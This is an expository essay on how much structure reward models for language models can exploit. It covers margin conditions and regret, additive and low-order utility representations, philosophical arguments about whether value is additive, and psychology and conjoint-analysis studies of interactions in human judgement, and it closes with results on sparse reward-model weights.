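A developer who uses a reward model to pick the best response cares about regret, the average reward lost by taking the response with the highest estimate instead of the one that is truly best. Luo and colleagues bound this loss under a margin condition, which limits how often the best response is nearly tied with another. For each alternative, the fraction of prompts on which the best response wins with a probability of at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times

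t^(α/(1−α)).

The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means clearer preferences. With α = 1/2, for example, halving t at least halves the bound on the fraction of near-ties. The regret is then at most on the order of

(squared error)^(1/(3−2α)).

For a squared error of 0.01, ignoring constants, this gives 0.22 without a margin condition, 0.1 with α = 1/2, and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1. The condition makes errors in the estimated reward less harmful, though it doesn't make the reward easier to estimate. The result holds for any estimation method. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with two responses per prompt, regret rose as they replaced more of the choice probabilities with values between 40% and 60%.

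Without such a condition, ranking can be as hard as estimating. Yang shows this for classification, where the learner only has to decide whether a "yes" is more likely than a "no". For many classes of smooth functions, the worst-case rate is the same as for estimating the probability itself. In the hard cases, which resemble the bumps in the proof of Stone's lower bound, every probability is close to 1/2, so deciding which answer is more likely requires finding the sign of each bump. For any one fixed function, the classification error eventually falls faster than the estimation error, but how soon this happens depends on the function. Whether a reward model can rank well with little data therefore depends on how many of the options people consider nearly equal.

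If only the ranking matters, the Bradley-Terry formula isn't essential either. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the competing response. In their simulations, this worked better than a Bradley-Terry model when more than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and worse when fewer were. The classifier's score estimates the log-odds of beating a random opponent, which rises with the reward but not linearly. As with best-of-N pairs, the score can therefore contain interactions even when the reward is additive, so a method that assumes additivity may fit this score badly even if it fits the Bradley-Terry reward well.

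## When do preferences and values break down into separate parts?

Low-order structure greatly reduces the data needed to learn preferences, but only if people's reward functions have that structure. Economists and psychologists have worked out which patterns of preference an additive function can represent, and philosophers have argued since at least 1903 about whether value is additive.

### Independent features

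A group of features is preferentially independent if, when two options match on all other features, people's preference between them doesn't depend on what those matching values are. For example, someone comparing two equally long answers might prefer the one that is more accurate but less clear. If accuracy and clarity are preferentially independent of length, that person will make the same choice when both answers are twice as long. An additive reward has this property for every group of features, because the terms for the matching features cancel when we subtract one option's reward from the other's.

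Weak independence is a weaker condition that applies only to single features. For example, it holds for accuracy if more accuracy is always better, other things being equal. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give an example that meets this condition but not the stronger one. A school that cares about science compares students' marks in maths, physics and language. Among students with 40 in maths, it prefers one with 90 in physics and 60 in language to one with 60 in physics and 90 in language. Among students with 80 in maths, it has the opposite preference, because good maths marks make physics less important. Higher marks are always better, but no additive function fits both preferences, because 90 in physics plus 60 in language would have to be worth both more and less than 60 in physics plus 90 in language.

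Preferential independence is nearly enough for additivity. Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960, proved this using continuity, and Luce and Tukey gave an algebraic proof in 1964. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, state the algebraic version. It assumes that at least three features matter and that they vary finely enough for "restricted solvability". This means that if one value of a feature makes an option better than A and another makes it worse than A, some value makes it exactly as good as A. An additive function then represents a person's preferences if and only if:

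- The person can compare any two options, and the preferences are transitive (never A over B, B over C and C over A).
- Every group of features is preferentially independent.
- No difference on a feature is infinitely large compared with another, so enough small steps add up to any large one.

The curves for the individual features are then unique, except that we can add a constant to each or multiply them all by the same positive number.

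The proof uses steps on one feature to measure another. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant choosing an office would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. If the share were already 78%, it would have to rise to 88% for the consultant to accept the same five minutes. The two increases are therefore equally valuable, which gives two equal steps on the curve for clients. Repeating this with smaller steps traces out the whole curve.

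With only two features, preferential independence means that each feature has a consistent direction, which is true of any function that increases in both. The theorem then also needs the Thomsen condition. Let a, b and c be values of the first feature and a′, b′ and c′ be values of the second. If a person is indifferent between (a, a′) and (b, b′), and between (b, c′) and (c, a′), the condition requires that the person also be indifferent between (a, c′) and (c, b′). Additive rewards satisfy it because adding the first two equations and cancelling the shared terms gives the third.

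The reward x1 + x2 + min(x1, x2) increases in both features but violates this condition. It gives 0.75 to both (0.25, 0.25) and (0, 0.75), and 1 to both (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.25). The condition then requires (0.25, 1) and (0.5, 0.75) to be equally good, but their rewards are 1.5 and 1.75, so no additive function ranks options the way this reward does.

Solvability also excludes features with only a few possible values, as Gonzales points out, so the theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no features. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with two features of three values each, where the preferences are independent and have no ties, but no additive function fits them. They add that no finite list of conditions characterises additivity for all finite sets of options. For any particular finite set, however, linear programming can check whether an additive function fits a list of preferences. This check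 assumes the preferences contain no mistakes, so it isn't directly suitable for ordinary preference data.

### Preferences between gambles

Choices between gambles also show how much better one option is than another. A person's utility function is additive if and only if they are indifferent between any two gambles that give each feature the same probabilities, a condition called additive independence. Suppose one gamble gives a 50% chance of an answer that is accurate and relevant, and a 50% chance of one that is neither. The other gives a 50% chance of an accurate but irrelevant answer, and a 50% chance of a relevant but inaccurate one. In both gambles, each feature has a 50% chance of being present, so additive independence requires indifference. Someone whose utility is accuracy times relevance values the first gamble at 1/2 and the second at zero, so they are not indifferent.

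This matters when a developer evaluates a system one feature at a time. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, prove that a plan with higher expected utility on every feature is also better overall if utility is additive. They show that this can fail without additivity, using a counterexample with two plans. The first plan gives (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. The second gives each of these a quarter of the time and (1/3, 1/3) the remaining half. The first plan has a higher average on both features, 1/2 against 5/12. But if utility is the product of the two features, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second has 1/18.

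In 1967, Peter Fishburn extended additive independence to groups of features. Under generalized additive independence (GAI), a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give every group on a chosen list the same joint probabilities. Utility is then a sum of parts, one for each group:

u(x) = Σ_S u_S(x_S),

where S runs over the groups on the list and x_S contains the features in S. If no group has more than m features, this is a low-order function. Grabisch and Labreuche also characterise such functions without gambles. For pairs, the condition is that

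u(y1, y2, rest) − u(x1, y2, rest) − u(y1, x2, rest) + u(x1, x2, rest)

doesn't depend on the remaining features, and the same holds for every other pair of features. In other words, two features may interact, but a third can't change how they do so.

The separate parts of a GAI function are not unique. If two groups share a feature, we can add any function of that feature to one part and subtract it from the other without changing the total. Functional ANOVA removes this ambiguity because its parts are unique. Grabisch and Labreuche show that a part of a GAI function can decrease in its features even when the total increases in all of them. But for utilities built from pairs, they prove that if the total always increases in each feature, one can choose parts that never decrease. This makes it much easier to impose a rule such as "more accuracy is never worse", because the number of constraints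 grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

The 2-additive Choquet integral is a more restricted model. It first converts each feature to a score u_i between 0 and 1 on a common scale, and then computes

r(x) = Σ_i w_i·u_i + Σ_(i<j) w_ij·min(u_i, u_j),

where all the weights add up to one. A positive w_ij rewards options that do well on both features, and a negative one means that the two features partly substitute for each other. The school's preferences fit this form with

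0.5·maths + 0.5·physics + 0.4·language − 0.4·min(maths, physics).

If both students have 40 in maths, the one who is better at physics gets 73 and the one who is better at language gets 70. If both have 80 in maths, the student who is better at physics gets 77 and the other gets 82.

In general, a Choquet integral can include such a term for every group of features. So can the multilinear model that Ha and Haddawy describe, which uses products in place of minimums. It applies when preferences between gambles on any single feature don't depend on the fixed values of the others. If that holds for every group as well, utility is either additive or has the form

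1 + k·u = (1 + k·k1·u1) · … · (1 + k·kd·ud),

where k and k1, …, kd are constants.

The models have the following numbers of free parameters for 20 features with five possible values each, excluding the constant that preference data can't determine. In models that use scores, each feature's worst value scores 0 and its best scores 1.

| Model | What the learner estimates | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
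| Additive | 20 curves | 80 |
| Multiplicative | 20 curves and one interaction constant | 81 |
| 2-additive Choquet | 20 curves and a weight for each feature and pair | 270 |
| GAI, ten known groups of three | A table for each group | At most 1,240 |
| GAI, all pairs | A table for each pair | 3,120 |
| General Choquet or multilinear | 20 curves and a weight for each group | About 1 million |
| No structure | A reward for each option | 95 trillion |

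The multiplicative model has interactions of every order but only one more parameter than the additive model, because the form of the interactions is fixed in advance. GAI does not restrict the shape of each part, so the number of parameters grows exponentially with the size of its largest group. For example, *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) uses eight parameters for a group of three yes-or-no features. The paper also reports that people can meaningfully compare options only if the options involve at most about five or six features, which is a practical reason to ask about small groups.

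### Liking balance does not imply an interaction

In Herin and colleagues' example, a person prefers (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). No linear function fits this preference, but the additive function √x1 + √x2 does, since it gives (0.5, 0.5) a reward of 1.41 and the other two a reward of 1. The example therefore doesn't show that the person cares about the combination of the two features.

The paper's model needs an interaction here only because it fixes each feature's curve in advance, with 0.5 worth half as much as 1. A learner that fits the curves and the interactions together doesn't need that interaction.

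If the square roots are the explanation, extra accuracy is worth less when an answer is already accurate, however relevant the answer is, but if the explanation is a bonus for balance, the value of extra accuracy depends on relevance. Telling the two apart requires changing accuracy by the same amount at two levels of relevance.

### Additivity depends on the scale

When all features are positive, x1·x2 ranks options in the same order as log x1 + log x2, so we can't tell from a person's rankings alone whether the features are added or multiplied. The same choice arises in classical physics, where the usual representations multiply two quantities but taking logarithms gives an equally satisfactory sum (Luce and Narens, 1983).

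Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can tell from choice probabilities whether a reward breaks down into separate parts, because the probabilities determine every difference in reward. Suppose two answers have relevance (x1) of 0.8 and 0.4 and the same accuracy (x2). If the reward is 5·x1·x2, people choose the more relevant answer 88% of the time when accuracy is 1 and 73% of the time when it is 0.5. If the reward is log x1 + log x2, they choose it 67% of the time in both cases.

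An additive reward requires more than preferential independence. Suppose 90% of people choose the more accurate of two relevant answers, but only 55% choose the more accurate of two irrelevant ones. The majority prefers accuracy both times, so these choices are consistent with preferential independence. But the log-odds differ, at 2.2 and 0.2, so accuracy and relevance interact with a strength of 2.0 on the reward scale.

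However, such an interaction may not come from people's values. Annotators may find it harder to judge accuracy in irrelevant answers and so choose more randomly. The Bradley-Terry model uses a fixed formula for all noise, so when fitted to these choices, it would give accuracy less weight in irrelevant answers.

A developer who only needs a ranking can allow for an unknown scale by modelling the reward as an increasing function of a sum of curves. This adds one curve to the additive model. If the outer function is smooth enough, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem still gives the same rate as for a function of one feature. This works for x1·x2, but not for x1 + x2 + min(x1, x2) or the school's preferences, which aren't additive on any scale.

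### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that some wholes have a value that differs from the sum of the values of their parts, and called them organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples. A well-coordinated team of mediocre footballers can beat a team of brilliant individualists, and a knife and fork are much more useful together than either is alone.

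Assumptions about additivity also affect arguments about right and wrong. In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who each want their cousin dead. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men's actions seem equally bad. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, so it can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

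In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects that this inference assumes a factor makes the same difference everywhere. Killing might be no worse than letting die in the case of the cousins and still be worse in others. For instance, many people think killing is generally worse than letting die, but see little difference between killing an attacker in self-defence and letting the attacker die. On this view, killing interacts with self-defence, so a single pair of cases can't show how much killing matters in general.

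Philosophers disagree about how to describe values that don't break down into separate parts. Some say each factor contributes a fixed amount but the amounts don't simply add up, while others say one factor's contribution depends on the others. Fitting a reward model can't show which description is right, because both lead to the same rewards.

Brown discusses a view attributed to Kant, on which happiness is good for a virtuous person but bad for a vicious one. Brown gives these illustrative values:

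| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average value is 3 both with and without happiness. Happiness therefore has no single-feature part in the functional ANOVA decomposition, and its whole effect is an interaction with virtue.

These examples rule out additive values, but most of them need only two or three interacting features, so they are compatible with a low-order reward. This is only weak evidence that values are low-order, because philosophers choose simple cases so that readers can hold everything else fixed. Moore's wholes may be more complicated. How well a football team plays could depend on all 11 players at once.

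### Redescribing the parts

In the Kantian example, the philosopher Graham Oddie removes the interaction by replacing happiness with another feature, whether the person gets what they deserve. A virtuous person deserves to be happy and a vicious one deserves to be unhappy. Virtue then adds 4 to the value, and getting what one deserves adds 2. There are still only two features, so this is a real simplification.

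Oddie's method removes the whole interaction here because of the numbers Brown chose. If an unhappy virtuous person had a value of 5 instead of 4, getting one's deserts would add 1 for virtuous people and 2 for vicious ones, and a small interaction would remain. The method fails on another view Brown describes, in which a life has value only when it is both virtuous and happy, and the other three cases are equally bad. No pair of yes-or-no features makes those values additive.

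Brown shows that additivity is always possible if we are free to choose the parts. In this approach, the parts of a complete description are the weaker statements that it implies, and the smallest parts each rule out just one of the possible cases. In the Kantian example there are four:

| Smallest part | Value |
|---|---|
| Not both virtuous and happy | −2 |
| Not both virtuous and unhappy | 0 |
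| Not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |
| Not both vicious and happy | 4 |

Someone who is virtuous and happy satisfies the last three statements, whose values add up to 6. The sums for the other three cases are also correct. In general, n cases give n equations for the values of n smallest parts, and these equations always have a solution, so additivity in this sense does not restrict the values of complete cases.

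Brown concludes that additivity matters only when the parts can exist on their own. Half of a painting can hang on a wall by itself, so it makes sense to ask whether the painting's value is the sum of the values of its halves. It is not the sum if the painting is good because the halves contrast. But nobody can be "not both virtuous and happy" without being only virtuous, only happy, or neither, so the value assigned to that part makes no practical difference.

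Brown's construction doesn't reduce how much a learner has to estimate, because there are as many values as there are cases. With 20 yes-or-no features, that is 1,048,576 values. The claim that value is additive affects how much data is needed only if someone also fixes a short list of features.

### Adding up reasons

Keeling argues in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that even simple moral decisions don't fit an additive model. In that model, each reason for an act has a weight, which is added if the reason applies and subtracted if it doesn't, and one ought to act if the total is above zero.

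In one of Keeling's examples, a witness ought to confirm an accusation only if doing so is both honest and just. In another, someone who passes a homeless person ought to give money if they have promised to, if it would be kind, or both. A model that adds up weighted reasons has to give the two reasons equal weight to fit either decision. If both weights are 1, the total is 2 when both reasons apply, −2 when neither does, and 0 when only one does. The model has to treat a total of 0 either as enough to act or as not enough, so it gets one of the two decisions wrong.

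Adding a constant to the total solves this problem. A constant of -1 gives the right answers for the witness, and +1 gives them for the passer-by. Keeling rejects this solution because the constant doesn't correspond to any reason people consider when they deliberate, and because different decisions need different constants even when the reasons are the same. For example, honesty and justice must both apply in the witness's case, but either would be enough reason to tell a friend about a mix-up over exam grades.

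In preference learning, the constant can naturally be read as the reward of the alternative, not acting, which people compare with the reward of acting. If there are two possible reasons to act and the reward of acting is the number that apply, people need both reasons when the alternative is worth 1.5, but only one when it is worth 0.5. An additive reward can therefore produce both kinds of decision if the features of the alternative account for the difference. If they don't, and the situation changes the threshold, the reward needs an interaction between the situation and the act, like the one between prompt and response.

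In another of Keeling's examples, which no constant can fix, two villains each plan to flip one of two switches, and a bomb goes off if exactly one of them succeeds. We should panic if only one villain gets past the guards, but not if both do or neither does. Defenders of additivity can reply that what ultimately matters is whether the bomb goes off, not whether the villains succeed. If the feature is whether the bomb goes off, the interaction disappears.

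### Can finer features remove every interaction?

In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz applies this reply generally. Schwarz enjoys cycling and music, but not both at once, because it is then impossible to focus on either. On this account, additivity seems to fail because the list of features was incomplete, since being able to focus matters too. Schwarz treats additivity as a rule for describing values systematically, not as a factual claim about them. Under this rule, if two things seem to interact, we should keep looking for what we really care about.

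Schwarz bases this rule on separability, the requirement that replacing one component with another always changes the total value in the same direction. By the theorems above, separability leads to additivity under certain background assumptions. A commenter on Schwarz's post questions one of these assumptions, restricted solvability. If the happiness of deserving people always matters more than that of undeserving people, the possible values may form two ranges separated by a gap that no level of happiness can reach. Schwarz agrees that the assumption might fail but suspects this isn't a serious problem.

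Schwarz also accepts that, as a last resort, the complete description of a situation could be the only feature that ultimately matters. Additivity is then true whatever people value, so we can't use it to infer how much data a learner needs. Schwarz's further factual claim, that most values do break down into separate features, would help a learner.

We can apply the same strategy to the moral example by adding "killing in self-defence" as a feature alongside "killing" and "self-defence". The reward is then additive in the three features, but the new feature is the product of the other two. Adding a feature for every pair gives a model equivalent to the pairwise one, with the same number of unknowns.

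If we don't know which combinations matter, the number of features can grow exponentially. The table below starts with 20 yes-or-no features and uses the previous section's rate for weighted sums. Ignoring constants, the squared error is about the number of features divided by the number of choices.

| Features added | Total features | Choices for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2,000 |
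| One for each pair | 210 | 21,000 |
| One for each pair and triple | 1,350 | 135,000 |
| One for each group of any size | 1,048,575 | 105 million |

The learner needs much less data if only a few of the added features matter. If ten of the million features have nonzero weights, the formula for sparse sums gives about 12,000 choices. With 1,000 original features it gives about 690,000, but there are then 10^301 possible combinations, far too many to search one by one. So finer features don't always require the full amount of data, but to learn from less, the learner needs either a short list of candidates or an efficient way to find the right ones.

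Everyday concepts often combine several facts into one feature, which reduces the number of features that have to interact. Self-defence, for example, typically depends on whether there was a threat, whether it was immediate, and whether the response was necessary and proportionate. A learner that starts from those facts has to learn how at least four of them interact with one another and with killing. If self-defence is already a feature, the learner only has to estimate how that feature interacts with killing. Concepts such as consent, fraud and negligence also condense complicated combinations of facts. If a language model has learned to recognise these concepts from ordinary text, a reward model built on its internal representations can use them without learning them from preference data.

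## What have studies of human judgement found about interactions?

Philosophers' examples show that some judgements involve interactions, but not how much those interactions matter across ordinary cases. Psychologists have tried to measure this since the 1960s. Usually, one person judges many cases described by the same few features, and the researchers split the variance of the judgements into single-feature parts and interactions. This amounts to a functional ANOVA decomposition of that person's ratings.

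### Doctors, brokers and clinicians

Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer introduced the method in a 1968 study of radiologists, who judged from signs on X-rays whether stomach ulcers were malignant. The radiologists often let the meaning of one sign depend on another, but these interactions had little overall influence on their judgements. A weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

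Slovic's *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968) then tried the method on two stockbrokers, whose work seemed more likely to involve interactions. Many analysts say, for instance, that nobody can interpret a change in a stock's price without knowing the volume of sales. One broker, Broker A, picked 11 features he would want to know before recommending a stock, and Slovic gave each feature two values, such as high or low. The 11 features have 2,048 combinations, so Slovic used a balanced selection of 128 hypothetical companies. Each broker rated all 128 on a nine-point scale, from a strong recommendation not to buy to a strong recommendation to buy, which took nine or ten hours.

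| | Broker A | Broker B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant single-feature parts | 6 | 7 |
| Statistically significant interactions | 6 | 5 |
| Variance explained by those single-feature parts | 72% | 80% |
| Variance explained by those interactions | 7% | 5% |
| Interactions' share of the total size of effects | 27% | 19% |

The last two rows describe the same interactions. Their figures differ because variance depends on the square of an effect's size. If one feature moves the rating by 1 point and an interaction moves it by 0.3, the interaction makes up 23% of the total size but only 8% of the variance. Slovic thought size might be the better guide to how brokers think, partly because it came closer to the weights the brokers said they gave each feature.

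Variance is the more relevant measure for a reward model because the error e is a root-mean-square difference, but 7% is still not negligible. Interactions make up about 9% of the explained variance for Broker A and 6% for Broker B. If we rescale the explained part of each broker's ratings to a standard deviation of one, the best additive fit has an error of about 0.30 for Broker A and 0.24 for Broker B. To get the error down to 0.1, interactions could make up no more than 1% of the explained variance.

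The interactions also seem to be real. The two brokers disagreed about most stocks, with a correlation of only 0.32 between their ratings, yet two interactions involving sales volume took almost the same form in both brokers' ratings. Broker A could also explain his interactions. He liked a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling, because it made up for poor earnings, but preferred a low yield when margins were rising, because he thought a growing company should be investing its profits.

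The table may understate how much the brokers relied on interactions. About 21% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and 15% in Broker B's remains unexplained, and each broker rated each company only once, so we can't separate inconsistency from interactions that the analysis missed. Eleven features form 55 pairs and 165 triples, too many to estimate from 128 ratings. Slovic cited earlier research to support assuming that interactions among many features were negligible, and noted that any such interactions would inflate the estimate of random error.

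A much larger dataset gives a similar picture. In the 1950s, Paul Meehl had 29 clinicians judge how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients was from 11 scores on a personality test. Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, reanalysed these judgements by adding one term to a weighted sum of the scores:

judgement = a + Σ_i b_i·x_i + c·√(Σ_i (z_i − z̄)²),

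where z_i is the standardised version of score x_i and z̄ is the patient's average standardised score. The last term measures how unevenly a patient scored. If c is positive, a patient with one alarming score and one reassuring score seems more ill than a patient with two middling ones. The term was positive and highly significant for 25 of the 29 clinicians, and it was larger on average for experienced staff than for trainees. But the full model explained an average of 58% of the variance in a clinician's judgements, and this term contributed only about one percentage point of that.

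Even this small effect may not be an interaction. Ganzach acknowledges that the clinicians could instead have been adding up curves that get steeper at high scores, just as curves that flatten out can explain a preference for balance. Ganzach prefers the interaction because it can account for results in several settings without a new set of curves for each. That is a reasonable argument about psychological theory, but an additive function would take much less data to learn. Most of this literature compares interactions with weighted sums, in which every curve is a straight line, so it tends to make additive functions look worse than they are.

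*A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a 1971 talk by Rorer, summarises ten years of research on human judgement at several American institutions. Psychologists had tried models with products, powers, logarithms and branching rules, but a weighted sum predicted judges' decisions about as well as any of them. Rorer cites a 1968 review by Lewis Goldberg for the claim that there were few exceptions.

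According to Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, weighted sums also predict numerical outcomes, such as students' grades, better than clinical intuition does. But a simple formula can predict grades well whether or not the people on an admissions committee think additively, so this finding doesn't show how people make judgements.

### Why additive models fit judges who don't add

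Rorer and colleagues suspected that their methods couldn't detect interactions, so they tested them on judges whose rules they knew. They programmed a computer to rate applicants to medical school by 11 different rules. Each applicant had a test score x, a grade average y and an interview rating z, all from 0 to 3, and the computer rated all 64 combinations. Five of the rules gave the following results:

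| Rule | Variance from single-feature parts | Variance from interactions |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2y + 3z | 100% | 0% |
| (x + y)² | 94% | 6% |
| A lookup table with six categories | 90% | 10% |
| x·y | 78% | 22% |
| y² if x is low, z if x is high | 56% | 44% |

Even when a judge only multiplies the scores, a weighted sum of them has a correlation of 0.88 with that judge's ratings. Rorer thought that a researcher who saw these results without knowing the rules would dismiss the interactions as too small to matter for every rule except the last.

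The earlier decomposition of x1·x2 explains why products look so additive. If the two features are independent, each with mean μ and variance v, the single-feature parts have variance μ²v each and the interaction has variance v². The additive share of the variance is therefore

2μ² / (2μ² + v).

This share depends on where the features happen to lie, even though the rule is always the same:

| Range of both features (evenly spread) | Additive share of x1·x2 |
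|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 98% |
| 0 to 1 | 86% (6/7) |
| −0.5 to 1 | 40% |
| −1 to 1 | 0% |

When both features are positive, raising x1 always raises the reward, and x2 only affects how much. An additive model captures the direction of this effect and its average size. When the features range from −1 to 1, the effect of x1 changes sign with x2 and averages out to zero, as it did for car makes and colours.

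Other rules behave the same way if more of a feature always moves the judgement in the same direction, whatever the other features are. For example, if a judge goes by the worse of two scores, min(x1, x2), and both are spread evenly from 0 to 1, single-feature parts account for 80% of the variance. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave this consistent direction as one of the main reasons why weighted sums predict so well. Most of the problems that psychologists had studied had this property.

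A good additive fit is fairly strong evidence that each feature has a consistent direction on average, but only weak evidence that features don't interact. Whether the fit carries over to a new kind of judgement depends on whether features there reverse each other's effects. Rorer thought such reversals were rare. In more than ten years of looking, the Oregon group had found good examples only among stock-market indicators, such as heavy trading, which is a good sign in a rising market and a bad one in a falling market. But reversals seem easy to find in what people want from a written answer, since extra length helps with some questions and hurts with others. It would therefore be risky to assume that an additive model would predict judgements of chatbot answers as well as it predicted judgements of medical-school applicants.

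Correlated features also hide interactions. Rorer points out that if an applicant's scores are all high or all low, every sensible rule leads to the same decision. The decisions differ for an applicant whose scores are excellent except for a terrible one, who would be rejected under one admissions policy and admitted under another. If such applicants are rare in the data, a model can predict poorly for them and still have a high average accuracy.

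Interactions are even harder to detect when judges are inconsistent. Rorer added random errors to the simulated ratings until two sets of ratings by the same judge had a correlation of only 0.60. For the judge who multiplies, a weighted sum fitted to one set predicted the other with a correlation of 0.68, and a model that included products reached 0.76. Both predicted the judge's ratings better than the judge's own earlier ratings did, because a fitted formula averages out random errors. This is encouraging for learning from noisy preference data, but it also means that a reward model can predict people's choices better than their own past choices do and still have the wrong structure.

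### Choices between products

The brokers and clinicians were estimating facts, such as whether a price would rise. Conjoint analysis is closer to preference learning. Market researchers show people several hypothetical products, record which one they choose, and infer how much each attribute contributes to the choice. The standard model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to three or more options. Researchers often leave out interactions because estimating them would require longer surveys.

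Judgements of appearance may be an exception, since a long bonnet may suit a low car but not a tall one. Sylcott, Michalek and Cagan (2013), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Interaction Effects in Visual Conjoint Analysis*, showed 109 people outlines of cars that varied in ground clearance, body height, bonnet length and boot length. Each attribute had three levels, which gives 81 designs. Each person answered 24 questions by choosing one of three cars. Eighteen of the questions were used to fit the models and six to test them.

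| | Additive model | Model with all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 | 32 |
| Test choices predicted correctly | 47% | 45% |
| Average error in each design's predicted share of choices | 16 points | 14 points |
| Gain in log-likelihood over random guessing (test choices) | 12 | 38 |

Whether the interactions helped depends on which row we look at. The difference in correct predictions is about 13 of the 654 test choices and could easily be chance. On log-likelihood, the measure that developers use to fit reward models, interactions tripled the gain over guessing, but the gain was tiny with or without them. The typical probability that the model gave to the car a person chose was 34% without interactions and 35% with them, compared with 33% for guessing. Sylcott and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the complexity of the shapes and to differences in taste, which a single pooled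 model can't capture. There were also only six test questions, so one or two could account for most of the improvement.

Sylcott and colleagues got a clearer result by simulating 102 respondents who almost always chose the flattest of three straight lines. When they described each line by the heights of its two ends, an additive model predicted 39% of the choices, no better than a model with no information. A model with interactions predicted 77%, about the most possible given ties between equally flat lines. This is a case of reversal, because raising the right end flattens the line only if the left end is higher. When they described the same lines by slope and the height of one end, the additive model also predicted 77%, and adding interactions did not improve its predictions.

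In another simulation, the respondents wanted a vase as close to square as possible, and their preferences had no interactions by design. In a model fitted to 27 questions, all 12 interaction terms were nevertheless statistically significant. The model predicted 76% of new choices correctly with or without them. When Sylcott and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 random surveys, including the interactions raised the average error in predicted shares from 1 to 3 percentage points.

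The false interactions probably come from the assumed noise. About 98% of the simulated respondents picked the best vase, whether it was slightly or much better than the others. An additive reward can't reproduce this pattern if the odds of a choice depend on the size of the difference, so the interaction terms partly compensated for the mismatch. Real preference data could produce false interactions in the same way.

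### Moral dilemmas

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare and recorded about 40 million decisions. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported the average effect of each feature in 2018. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. These averages correspond to single-feature parts, so they would look much the same whether or not the features interacted.

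In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths looked for what such simple accounts leave out. Individual choices are noisy, so a simple model's largest errors are often just unusual choices. They therefore trained a neural network on a large part of the data and looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from those of a simple choice model. These disagreements probably reflected real patterns that the simple model lacked.

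Some of the patterns Agrawal and colleagues found are interactions between two features. People's preference for saving humans over animals was weaker when the human was a criminal, and they held illegal crossing against adults more than against children. New experiments confirmed both effects. Both are easy to understand and involve few features, which fits the idea that moral preferences are low-order. But the method favours such patterns, because a researcher has to recognise and name an interaction before adding it to the model, and is unlikely to do that for an interaction between six features.

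### What these designs can miss

Interactions take more data to measure than average effects. Suppose people rate n answers, a quarter of them in each combination of accurate or inaccurate and relevant or irrelevant, and the ratings have noise of standard deviation σ. The average effect of accuracy is the difference between two averages of n/2 ratings each, with a standard error of 2σ/√n. The interaction is the difference between the effect of accuracy in relevant answers and its effect in irrelevant ones. It involves four averages of n/4 ratings each, so its standard error is 4σ/√n, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, measuring it with the same relative precision takes 16 times as much data.

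An interaction of that size would matter to anyone using the ratings, since accuracy would count for two-thirds more in relevant answers than in irrelevant ones. But if accuracy and relevance have equal average effects, the interaction accounts for only 3% of the variance. Researchers could easily miss it, or find it and dismiss it as negligible.

For Slovic's Broker A, an interaction had to explain roughly 0.7% of the variance to be statistically significant. Thirty interactions that each explained 0.3% would have gone largely undetected, although together they would explain more of the variance than the interactions Slovic found. Low statistical power also affects studies of what experts ought to do. Ganzach used the hospitals' diagnoses to test whether uneven scores really are a sign of psychosis. The effect was not significant, but Ganzach calculated that the test had less than a 10%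 chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

The choice of features probably matters more than the number of ratings. Broker A's list included the price-earnings ratio, which combines two numbers, and a written forecast of the company's prospects, in which an analyst had already weighed new products, politics and the economy. A broker given the raw facts behind those summaries would have had to combine them, and the ratings would probably have shown many more interactions. Experimenters who give judges a short list of meaningful features have often removed interactions in the same way before the study begins. The small interactions in these studies are therefore evidence about features that people have already refined, and we can expect similar results from a reward model only if its features are equally well chosen.

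## Do reward models for language models show simple structure?

A default reward model is additive in the language model's internal numbers by construction, so we can't tell from its final layer whether features that a person could name, such as accuracy and length, interact. If people's choices depended on an interaction between ten named features, earlier layers could compute that interaction and pass it to the final layer as a single number.

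Counting how many internal numbers affect the reward is also tricky, because the count depends on the coordinates. We can rotate the axes of the model's internal state so that one points along the weight vector. Every prediction stays the same, but a single number now determines the reward. A small count is evidence of simple preferences only if something other than the preference data fixed the axes.

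### Sparse weights

Yao and colleagues, whose theorem gives the rate for sparse weighted sums, also fitted reward models to two public datasets of comparisons, rm-static for machine-written responses and SHP for human-written ones. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the final layer's weights to make those weights sparse. When they trained the whole language model, the penalty raised accuracy on new choices by about one percentage point.

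| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
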